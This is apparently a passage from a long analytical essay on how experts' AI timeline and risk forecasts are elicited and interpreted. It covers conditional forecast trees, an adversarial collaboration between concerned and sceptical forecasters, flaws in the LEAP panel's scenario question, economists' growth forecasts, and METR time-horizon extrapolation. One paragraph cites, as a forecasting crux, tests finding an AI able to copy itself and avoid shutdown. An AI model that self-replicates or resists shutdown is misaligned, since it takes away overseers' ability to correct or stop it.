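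The study's target was extinction, so it doesn't show which events would be most informative about the date of AGI. An interviewer could follow the same steps with "AGI by 2035" as the ultimate question. But the figure of nine times wouldn't apply, because an event may greatly change when someone expects AGI while barely changing whether they expect it to be fatal.

One platform question asked whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The superforecasters thought this about 53% likely and the experts about 60% likely. Yet learning the answer would settle 4.2% of the experts' uncertainty about extinction and only 0.14% of the superforecasters'. If machines did reach that level, the experts would multiply their risk estimate by 1.4 on average, while the superforecasters would barely change theirs. Only four experts answered this question, so the exact figures matter less than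 the pattern, in which the two groups give similar timelines but draw very different conclusions from them.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute had already used conditional questions to investigate a larger disagreement. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks on it in spring 2023. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

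The participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, which in this project were events, usually ones that would be settled by 2030, that would change their estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had gone from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project.

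One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar testing organisation, would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. The institute estimated that settling one of the top cruxes in 2030 would close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of forecasters, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

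Comparing two invented pairs of forecasters helps explain why a good question might close so little of a gap. In each pair, the two forecasters start 48 percentage points apart on the probability of AGI by 2035.

| Forecaster | Chance of automated research by 2029 | AGI by 2035 if it happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | AGI by 2035 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
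| Ben | 10% | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| Carla | 50% | 90% | 38% | 64% |
| David | 50% | 20% | 12% | 16% |

Anna and Ben disagree only about whether machines will soon do AI research, so they will agree completely in 2029, whichever of them is right. Carla and David expect the same thing in 2029 but draw different conclusions from it. Their forecasts will be 70 points apart if the research is automated and 26 points apart if it isn't, which still averages 48. An observer who knows only the last column can't tell the two pairs apart.

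The concerned and sceptical groups were much more like Carla and David. The institute found that different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained little of their disagreement, at least for the events it examined. It also found that economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were poor cruxes. The concerned participants tended to choose cruxes about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics tended to choose cruxes about lethal technologies and AI systems that had visibly tried to gain power.

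They even agreed about one long-range timeline. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The researchers admit that they don't fully understand what the sceptics expect to happen between the two events. The institute would have missed this disagreement if it had asked only when powerful AI would arrive.

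According to the institute, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, which it counts as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the stalemate. A reader of the institute's summary found one exception. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first point in that group's own account, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Adversarial collaborations also commonly fail to change opponents' minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of the scholars asked about their own collaborations said that anyone had changed their beliefs, while 24% said nobody had and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

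For both groups, one very informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk. Following peers could be sensible, because if several well-informed colleagues become worried, they have probably seen something worrying. It could also come from a wish to agree with friends. The conditional answer is the same in either case, so it shows that other people's opinions matter to a forecaster but not why.

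### Forecasts as parameters

Molly Hickman, who worked on both of these projects, has argued that conditional forecasts can do more than rank questions. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, she treats each probability as a parameter, or adjustable number, in the expert's model. Experts build a diagram by asking themselves why they believe something, adding the event that comes to mind, and repeating the question for that event. Another person can then examine the diagram, criticise it and fill in different numbers.

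Hickman thinks this is worth the effort because experts know a lot but struggle to express their knowledge as probabilities. In her example, an expert first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then considers how likely a related event is, and how likely the original event would be with and without it. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance. Hickman thinks the change shows that the related event was worth considering.

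Hickman therefore doesn't require the numbers to be consistent when she calculates the value of information. This favours questions that merely make people think. Suppose our expert had left her overall probability of AGI at 30% while her conditional forecasts implied 40%. The news about automated research would then score 37% of the maximum instead of 30%, entirely because of the mismatch. Or suppose she says 30% at first and then, on reflection, gives AGI a 40% chance whether or not research is automated. Her forecast would then not depend on automation, yet the question would score 3.7%, slightly more than the superforecasters' average for the top near-term question. Hickman is right that such a question was useful to ask, but a government deciding what to monitor needs to know which answers would be useful, so the expert should first make her numbers consistent.

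Hickman's more important point is that people who disagree may be thinking with different basic concepts, which she calls primitives. She imagines two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, so once he knows how a government handled one crisis, a question about the next adds little. Bernice thinks each crisis tests something different and wants to ask about both. If a researcher gives them the same list of questions, Arjun will seem to find half of it unimportant, when he has already taken that half into account.

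Something like this may have happened in the trees study. One question was conditional on no AI system being both generally capable and demonstrably aligned by 2070. Under that condition, the experts' estimates of extinction risk rose to 1.5 times their previous level on average, while the superforecasters' fell to 0.8 times. McCaslin and her co-authors suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world in which nobody had built AGI, so there was nothing to align. The experts presumably pictured AGI that nobody could control. Both readings fit the wording, so the groups may have agreed about the risk in each world and disagreed only about which world the question described.

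Hickman suggests that people build their own trees and then make forecasts on each other's. They could see whether they disagree about a probability, about how much one event affects another, or about which events belong in the tree. This takes more time than a survey with a fixed list, and the results are harder to average. Neither drawback matters much for two people who want to know why their dates differ by thirty years.

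### Evidence and causes

A conditional forecast is what the expert would believe if she learned that something had happened, which can differ from what she would expect if someone *made* it happen. Suppose our expert thinks the field is equally likely to be in a fast period or a slow one. In a fast period, research is automated by 2029 and AGI has a 70% chance by 2035. In a slow period, research isn't automated and AGI has a 10% chance. Her conditional forecasts are the same 70% and 10% as before, but automation is now only a symptom of fast progress. If a government banned automated research during a fast period, the chance of AGI might remain at 70%.

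McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their trees to causes or ask interviewees which links were causal, and this has confused some readers. The experts thought extinction would be more likely if, by 2030, AI systems had shut many people out of voting, banking or the internet. This surprised a commenter on the institute's 2024 forum post about *Conditional Trees*, because such an incident could frighten governments into reducing the danger. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that very few experts had answered and that they might not expect this kind of incident to prompt a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, where the question was about incidents that killed many people or did great damage, the concerned group did expect lower risk afterwards. An incident can be a sign of danger and also lead people to reduce it, and a single conditional probability combines the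 two effects.

An interviewer who wants to know about causes has to ask about something that people could decide to do. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel did this early on by asking people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence for dates both with and without extra funding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the survey had only 21 participants, that most of them expected human-level AI in the coming decades, and that 18 answered follow-up questions by email.

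Comparing someone's AGI dates with and without extra funding can reveal something about their model that neither date reveals alone. A person who expects AGI decades sooner with more money must think that the field is short of staff, computers or time. Someone who, like Sarah Constantin, thinks that AGI depends on new concepts might give nearly the same date twice. But a respondent could guess that more money means faster progress and subtract ten years without using a model. A better test would be to ask what the money should buy, and whether ten times as much would make ten times the difference.

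### Whether the stated updates are real

A conditional forecast also predicts how the forecaster will change her mind. Our expert has said that if AI research is automated by 2029, she will put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 70%. Nobody knows yet whether people update their AI forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to their participants once the 2030 questions have been settled. This won't be a clean test, because the participants will have learned many other things by then. If our expert says 50% in 2029 despite automated research, she may have misjudged how she would react, or she may have responded sensibly to a shortage of computer chips.

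An easier test is to ask the same person the same question twice. The superforecasters rated the near-term questions quickly at first and more carefully later. For five of the eight, the two sets of VOI scores were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated. All eight scored a question about rapid growth in AI revenue at zero in the quick round, but it ranked second in the careful round. The question about voting and banking ranked first because of one person's 25%, but that person had given the identically worded question 1.8% in the quick round.

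Scores for the later questions were much steadier, and five of the eight people gave very similar ones in both rounds. We would also hope that twenty minutes of thought improves on a one-minute answer. Still, the scores should have changed less if they recorded a settled model.

Thinking about the questions may change the forecast. When the superforecasters worked through the sixteen combinations some months later, their average probability of extinction had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Almost all the increase came from two people, who had each roughly quadrupled their estimate. The researchers say the cause may have been events in the meantime or the exercise of imagining the combinations.

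It is hard to tell whether a conditional tree uncovers a model or creates one. Interviewees in the trees study got about ten minutes of introduction and roughly fifteen minutes for each event, and many said the format led them to think in new ways. That is useful for anyone who wants better questions, but it also means that some of the reasoning in the trees can't have produced the forecasts interviewees had given a few minutes earlier.

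An informative question doesn't show that its author has a model either. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Hickman and Agrawal asked half the people in a room to write cruxes for difficult questions and the other half to judge the cruxes by making forecasts. They mixed in cruxes from a version of the language model GPT-3.5 that they had trained for the task, without telling the judges which were which. Measured by the judges' forecasts, the machine's cruxes were on average more informative than the people's. The contest was very small, but it suggests that someone with no view about a subject could still produce a tree that looks thoughtful.

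Consistent answers don't prove much either, because once the expert knows the law of total probability, she can make up three of her numbers and calculate the fourth. An interviewer could make this harder by asking about a different event a few weeks later, such as a halving of spending on AI data centres before 2030. Suppose she gives that a 20% chance, and AGI by 2035 only a 10% chance if it happens. Her overall forecast of 40% then implies a chance of about 47% if it doesn't. Someone with a model should come close to that figure without doing the sum. If she says 70%, her two sets of answers put AGI by 2035 at 40% and 58%, and the interviewer can ask her which she believes.

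## What do scenario questions and panel-judged questions measure?

A scenario question describes a whole future and asks how likely or how fitting the description is, whereas a conditional question changes one thing about the future and leaves the expert to imagine the rest. Scenario questions can be easier for someone with a general picture of where AI is heading but no separate forecasts for robots, software and medicine. When the date arrives, the world may match the description in some ways but not in others, so somebody has to judge the overall fit. The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel of experts make this judgment. Its forecasters are therefore predicting what experts will say about AI, and what they expect AI to do is only part of that prediction.

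### The panel

Murphy and colleagues started LEAP in June 2025 and plan to survey the same people every month for at least three years. They wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies, researchers at policy organisations, and people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with around 16 minutes for the whole ESPAI questionnaire.

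From the second year, panellists will answer some questions again, so the researchers will be able to see whether individuals have changed their minds.

Murphy and colleagues worry about honesty as well as effort. They write that even thoughtful participants might not report their true beliefs, "instead using the survey to express their preferences". Their remedy is to pay people more for accurate forecasts, which works only if every question eventually has an answer. Published numbers settle questions about electricity use or benchmark scores, but there is no such number for the general state of AI in 2030, so the panel decides the answer.

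### Three futures for 2030

One question in the first survey describes three ways AI might look at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the scenarios again in a survey about the economy and summarised them. These are some of the details:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
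| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Household robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |

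The descriptions concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if a system is about as reliable as the professionals who did that work in 2025, and costs no more than their pay.

Panellists had to say, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose rapid and 28% would choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

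Murphy and colleagues initially reported these figures as the chances that the scenarios would happen. Four days after the report came out, Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard kept adding to the post for several weeks.

### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard's main objection was that someone who expects little progress has no suitable option. Bouchard thought the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and that the lowest option should have been one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031. A respondent who expects stagnation can still choose "slow" as the closest of the three. But people often take the range of options as a hint about what is reasonable, which psychologists call anchoring. If even the lowest option includes robots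 that unload dishwashers, a respondent may think informed people consider this the minimum, and raise her own forecast.

The researchers read the same description very differently. Connacher Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a future in which progress will "plateau at close-to-current levels". In a reply to Bouchard's post, Murphy said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Another reader found this hard to believe, since the scenario has AI matching a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks of up to an hour.

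Calling the slow scenario "nearly AGI" is hard to defend, because in it AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Some of what the scenario describes was also close to being achieved when Bouchard wrote. Figure was showing its dishwasher robot two months later, although a demonstration doesn't meet the scenario's standards of cost and reliability.

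Bouchard still had a good point about the format. If some respondents think "slow" describes today's systems and others think it describes a large advance, two people can both answer 28% while expecting very different amounts of progress. The reader who was surprised by Murphy's comment proposed defining the slow option as "no significant improvement" since 2025 and asking separately what AI can do now.

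Murphy replied that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. One asks how AI's effect on the world by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale from technologies like the video recorder up to the printing press and beyond. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI's effect would be at the level of the printing press or higher, and only a 15% chance that it would be at the level of the video recorder or lower. This is evidence that the scenario question wasn't hiding a large group of sceptics, but it is modest evidence because the 2040 question concerns a later date and AI's effects rather than its abilities.

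The rapid scenario may distort the answers in the opposite direction, because it combines superhuman research and writing with robots that can work almost anywhere. A panellist who agreed with Dario Amodei about intellectual work but expected robots to lag behind could reasonably choose "moderate". Karger and colleagues saw this pattern in their respondents' written explanations. Those who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. So a low figure for "rapid" doesn't necessarily mean that the experts reject company leaders' predictions.

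Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was including tests of framing effects and would share the results, but the institute doesn't appear to have published them yet. One useful test would be to show half the panelists, chosen at random, a set of options shifted one step down: stagnation, the old slow scenario and the old moderate scenario. If the middle option still got about half the predicted votes, respondents would be reacting more to the layout than to the descriptions.

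### Closest match or complete match

Bouchard also criticized the institute for announcing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Respondents only had to predict which description would come *closest* to what happens. The rapid scenario might be the closest match for a world in which AI does research very quickly but writes dull novels, or for one in which AI has advanced far beyond that scenario.

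The difference could be large. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that "rapid" will be the closest match, but only a third of those futures include every feat on the list. Her probability for the scenario as written is then 10%. Murphy accepted the criticism and promised to put "best matching" back into the report.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The most serious mistake was treating a prediction of how many people will vote for something as the probability that it will happen. Bouchard was unsure about this mistake at first, and titotal, another contributor to the forum, worked out the details and persuaded the institute.

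A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens. Because the boundaries between the scenarios are vague, she might also expect 20% to vote for it even if it doesn't. The form takes only one number, so she can't report all three estimates.

She might give the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

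0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

She might instead give the median share, which is 20% because there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. Both answers are reasonable, and both differ from her 23%.

The best answer depends on how the institute scores her. If the penalty is the square of her error, the expected penalty for answering s is

0.23(s − 90)² + 0.77(s − 20)²

and setting the derivative to zero gives s = 36. If the penalty is simply the size of the error, raising her answer from 20 to 21 costs her a point with probability 77% and saves her a point with probability 23%, so she should stay at 20. LEAP uses squared errors, so she should answer 36%. But few panellists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one, a superforecaster, later admitted to having misread the question as asking for a probability.

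A reader who wants to recover her belief has to work backwards. Let p be her probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that she expects to vote for it if it happens, and b the share if it doesn't. Her answer is s = pa + (1 − p)b, so

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

LEAP's published average of 23% could stand for very different beliefs, depending on what people assumed about the panel:

| Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
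|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Bouchard illustrated the problem with a hypothetical survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard reasons that a respondent who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. That is correct if the respondent reports her median. If she is scored by squared error, she should answer 51%, which is her probability. A predicted share can therefore work as a probability when everyone will agree on what happened, but experts judging AI in 2030 are unlikely to agree as closely as volcanologists would about an eruption.

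When the panel makes mistakes, predicted shares also tend to be less extreme than forecasters' beliefs. Suppose 10% of the panel will misjudge whether progress was rapid, whatever happens. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is impossible should answer 10%, and one who is certain of it should answer 90%. On this assumption, the question makes unlikely scenarios look more likely than respondents think they are, and makes respondents seem to agree more than they do. LEAP's figure for rapid progress could then be higher than the probability experts would give it, even though they answered the question correctly.

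### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute gave two reasons for asking about the panel's verdict. Researchers can score a prediction about votes in 2030, unlike an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". They also trust the whole panel more than any one member. Even if one member, Bob, would call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of how his colleagues will vote may still be useful.

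Bob's prediction is hard to interpret because it combines his view of AI with his view of his colleagues on the panel. If he predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid", he may be unsure about AI and trust the panel to recognise what happens. Or he may be sure that progress will be slow and think the panel votes almost at random.

The format could help respondents who are embarrassed by their own forecasts, since they don't have to present a view about AI as their own. But it also encourages them to think about what their colleagues find respectable, when researchers studying timelines want them to think about how AI will progress. A respondent who wrongly believes that her colleagues expect rapid progress will report that belief as her forecast.

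By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and announcement. The report now presents the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute still thought the error had little effect on its findings, which draw on many other questions. Titotal agreed that most of the report was unaffected, but pointed out that few of its 18 questions address AI progress so broadly and people often quote single results.

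Titotal also suggested asking panellists directly for the probability of each scenario, alongside a prediction that the institute can score. Nobody could score the direct answer, but the difference between a person's two answers would show how much they trust the panel. Researchers also wouldn't have to guess which question the person thought they were answering.

### When most of the panel must agree

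LEAP's question about AGI, whose results the institute published in June 2026, relies on the panel more safely because it depends on whether *most* panellists agree that AGI exists. Forecasters can give that yes-or-no outcome an ordinary probability, and a few stubborn panellists won't change the result.

A forecaster answering a panel-judged question is still predicting the panel's verdict. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of existing by some year. She thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the panel will recognise it if it exists, and a 5% chance that most will announce it by mistake if it doesn't. Her answer should be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%, which is lower than the 50% chance she gives AGI itself.

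Needing the panel's agreement could also make her date later. If she expects the technology in 2046 and then four years of argument about whether it qualifies, she should answer 2050. But a panel can agree too soon, for example if a system passes every test and then fails at ordinary jobs.

LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it comes. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057. The latest ESPAI round put an even chance of HLMI at 2042, about fifteen years earlier. The LEAP date to compare is 2057 rather than 2050 because ESPAI respondents didn't have to suppose that HLMI would arrive this century. The surveys' definitions also differ, and LEAP's is demanding.

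Nor does 40% have to be what the middle expert on the panel believes. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Agreement on AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Farid | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Grete | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The median answer is 80% in the first column and 50% in the second, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the three experts' own forecasts for 2050 is 30%. A journalist can correctly say that someone with both median views would give 40%, but there may be no such person on the panel.

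### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

A good forecast of what AI will be able to do isn't enough to predict its effect on the economy. Karger and colleagues asked about both between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 professionals from AI companies and 25 from AI policy organisations. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

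With such a low response rate, the sample may be unusual. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed them little. But the survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, so respondents had much more time to think than in most surveys of AI researchers.

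Respondents again considered which scenario a panel would choose for 2030, and the researchers treat their answers as probabilities. Respondents then forecast the US economy under each scenario and overall. These are the economists' results, with averages for the probabilities and medians for everything else:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
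| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%.

A rough check suggests that these answers fit together. Weighting the growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by the probabilities of the scenarios gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast. They match partly because the researchers looked for inconsistent answers and invited people to revise them.

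The growth forecasts under rapid progress are surprisingly low. In this scenario, machines outperform people at most intellectual and physical work by 2030, yet economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The US economy grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973. The AI specialists expected 5.3%, and no group came near the 30% that some writers have discussed. The economists did expect serious disruption to work, with the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one falling from about 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, or around 10 million jobs.

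The economists' written explanations suggest that many had a model. They argued that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that shortages of energy and chips would hold AI back, and that an ageing population and trade wars would slow growth anyway. If they are right, growth won't jump soon after AI becomes very capable, so fast growth in the early 2030s would be evidence against their model.

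A less flattering explanation is that respondents stayed too close to the past growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently. The researchers accept that this may have happened. Another is that respondents who found the rapid scenario far-fetched pictured something milder when asked to assume it. If only half the sample had seen the historical charts, the researchers could have measured how much the charts affected the answers.

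LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The panel's economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, twice the 10% in the economic study, yet the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid should add only 0.1 × (3.3 − 2.0) = 0.13 points to expected growth, which rounding could easily hide. The matching growth forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the economists hadn't connected the two forecasts.

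Karger and colleagues suggest that LEAP panellists may have given higher figures because they were different people or because they answered later. The LEAP answers were also closer together. The middle half of superforecasters gave the slow scenario between 15% and 34% in LEAP, but between 30% and 66% in the economic study. We would expect roughly this difference if LEAP again asked for shares of votes while the economic study asked for probabilities. But a change of mind over the winter could also have produced it.

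### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

People who disagree about how AI will affect the economy may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to it. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they mainly disagree about capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts into parts. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging their squared distances from the mean.

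We can draw a possible growth rate in three steps. First, we decide at random whether rapid progress happens, using the economists' average probability. Then we pick an economist at random, giving a better chance to those who thought that outcome more likely. Finally, we draw a growth rate from the range she considers possible in that case. If we repeat this many times, the results will vary for four reasons, and the researchers calculated how much each contributes.

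| Source of the variation | GDP growth, 2030 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what will happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists expect different outcomes in the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore contributes 16.1% of the variance in growth forecasts, and disagreement about AI progress only 0.3%. The AI specialists showed the same pattern. These groups resemble Carla and David, the invented forecasters who expected the same AI progress and drew different conclusions from it. But most of the variance comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement, because the typical economist is very unsure about growth whichever scenario she assumes.

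The method can also give the opposite result, as the researchers show with two hypothetical forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance, and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. In this example, disagreement about progress contributes 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects only 3%.

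A formula helps to explain the difference. If pᵢ is economist i's probability of rapid progress, and the average growth forecasts with and without it are m₁ and m₀, disagreement about progress contributes

Var(pᵢ) × (m₁ − m₀)²

In the hypothetical case, the probabilities lie 15 points either side of their average, and the average forecasts are 7.6% and 2.24%, a gap of 5.36 points. Disagreement over the probabilities therefore contributes (0.15 × 5.36)² = 0.65 to a total variance of 6.05. For the real economists, the two average forecasts are only about one percentage point apart, so even wide disagreement about AI has little effect on their growth forecasts.

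The economists disagreed widely about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If they had all expected rapid progress to add five points to growth instead of one, the same probabilities would have contributed about 25 times as much variance. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive economic growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. The researchers concede that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the AI industry. Their result doesn't explain why a typical economist and the head of an AI company disagree.

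The calculation might also exaggerate disagreement about effects. The researchers asked for a range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects, even though it comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

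This can't account for much of the result for growth. The median forecasts under slow and moderate progress are 0.6 points apart. Suppose that, when told to assume rapid progress won't happen, half the economists were certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress. Their forecasts would lie 0.3 points either side of the middle, which would contribute about 0.08 to a total variance of 2.23, or less than 4%. Disagreement about effects would still contribute more than 12%.

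A similar problem arises if two economists both assume rapid progress but have different machines in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was small, because the written explanations described broadly similar machines. They also found that economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely gave slightly higher growth forecasts than those who thought it unlikely, though the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal.

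An economist's growth forecast is very weak evidence about her AI timeline. If she expects rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, raising the probability she assigns to it from 5% to 20% should raise her forecast by only 0.15 points.

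## What happens when experts supply the parts of a timeline model instead of a date?

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher in the 1980s and early 1990s, liked to ask people with at least twenty years in the field how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. A translation researcher can answer by remembering what programs could do when she was a student, without having any opinion about AGI. The person asking then uses the answers to work out a date for human-level AI.

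### How far one subfield has come

If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

t × (1 − f) / f

Hanson's respondents typically said their subfield had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the past 20 years, and most saw no acceleration. A subfield that has come 10% of the way needs another 20 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 180 years, and one that has come 5% needs 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was two to four centuries away at that rate, much later than researchers usually say when asked for a date.

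The second half of his question matters a great deal. If the pace has been doubling every decade, then 3.3 points of the 10% covered in twenty years came in the first decade and 6.7 in the second. If it keeps doubling, the next three decades would add 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3 points, and the subfield would reach 100% in just under thirty years instead of the 180 it would take at a constant pace.

ESPAI asks researchers a version of Hanson's question about their own areas, and its 19-year estimate for 2023 came from that question. ESPAI's respondents are much newer to the field than Hanson's. In the 2016 round, the median respondent had worked in the field for six years, and 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, while 10% said the first half.

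The 19 years are close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI, which is mildly reassuring, but small changes in the answers would remove the match. Someone with six years' experience who thinks her area has come a quarter of the way implies another 18 years, and if she says a fifth, she implies 24. Few people can tell a fifth from a quarter when nobody has defined the distance. HLMI also can't arrive before the slowest area it needs. If vision needs ten more years, language fifteen and robotics fifty, the median answer is fifteen, but machines that can do every task are fifty years away.

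Hanson's question, like a conditional one, makes social signalling harder because few people know which answer would sound respectable. A researcher could still exaggerate her area's progress out of pride, or understate it because she wants a grant to finish the work.

### Counting doublings

Progress is easier to extrapolate if it has a unit. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

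To get from there to a date, a forecaster has to say how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must become. Suppose she thinks AI could take over a job once its horizon reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours. AI would get there in the summer of 2028, after 28 months, if each doubling takes four months, as recent measurements suggest, or in the spring of 2030, after 49 months, if each takes seven, as in METR's older trend.

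If she requires three work-years instead of one, she adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. She may also require a success rate above 50%. At 80% success, the same model's horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 9.3 doublings short of a work-year, so the wait at the faster rate grows from 28 months to 37.

These sums look more precise than they are. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the calculation starts at the limit of reliable measurement. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that, by the end of 2026, horizons would reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but would be closer to hours or days for 90% success on the same tasks.

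Most jobs include work that is harder to check than benchmark tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. He compared forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, and found that the length of real research task AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a forecaster can count the doublings in task length correctly and still predict too early a date, because she counted them on benchmark tasks instead of real work.

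### When each doubling is shorter than the last

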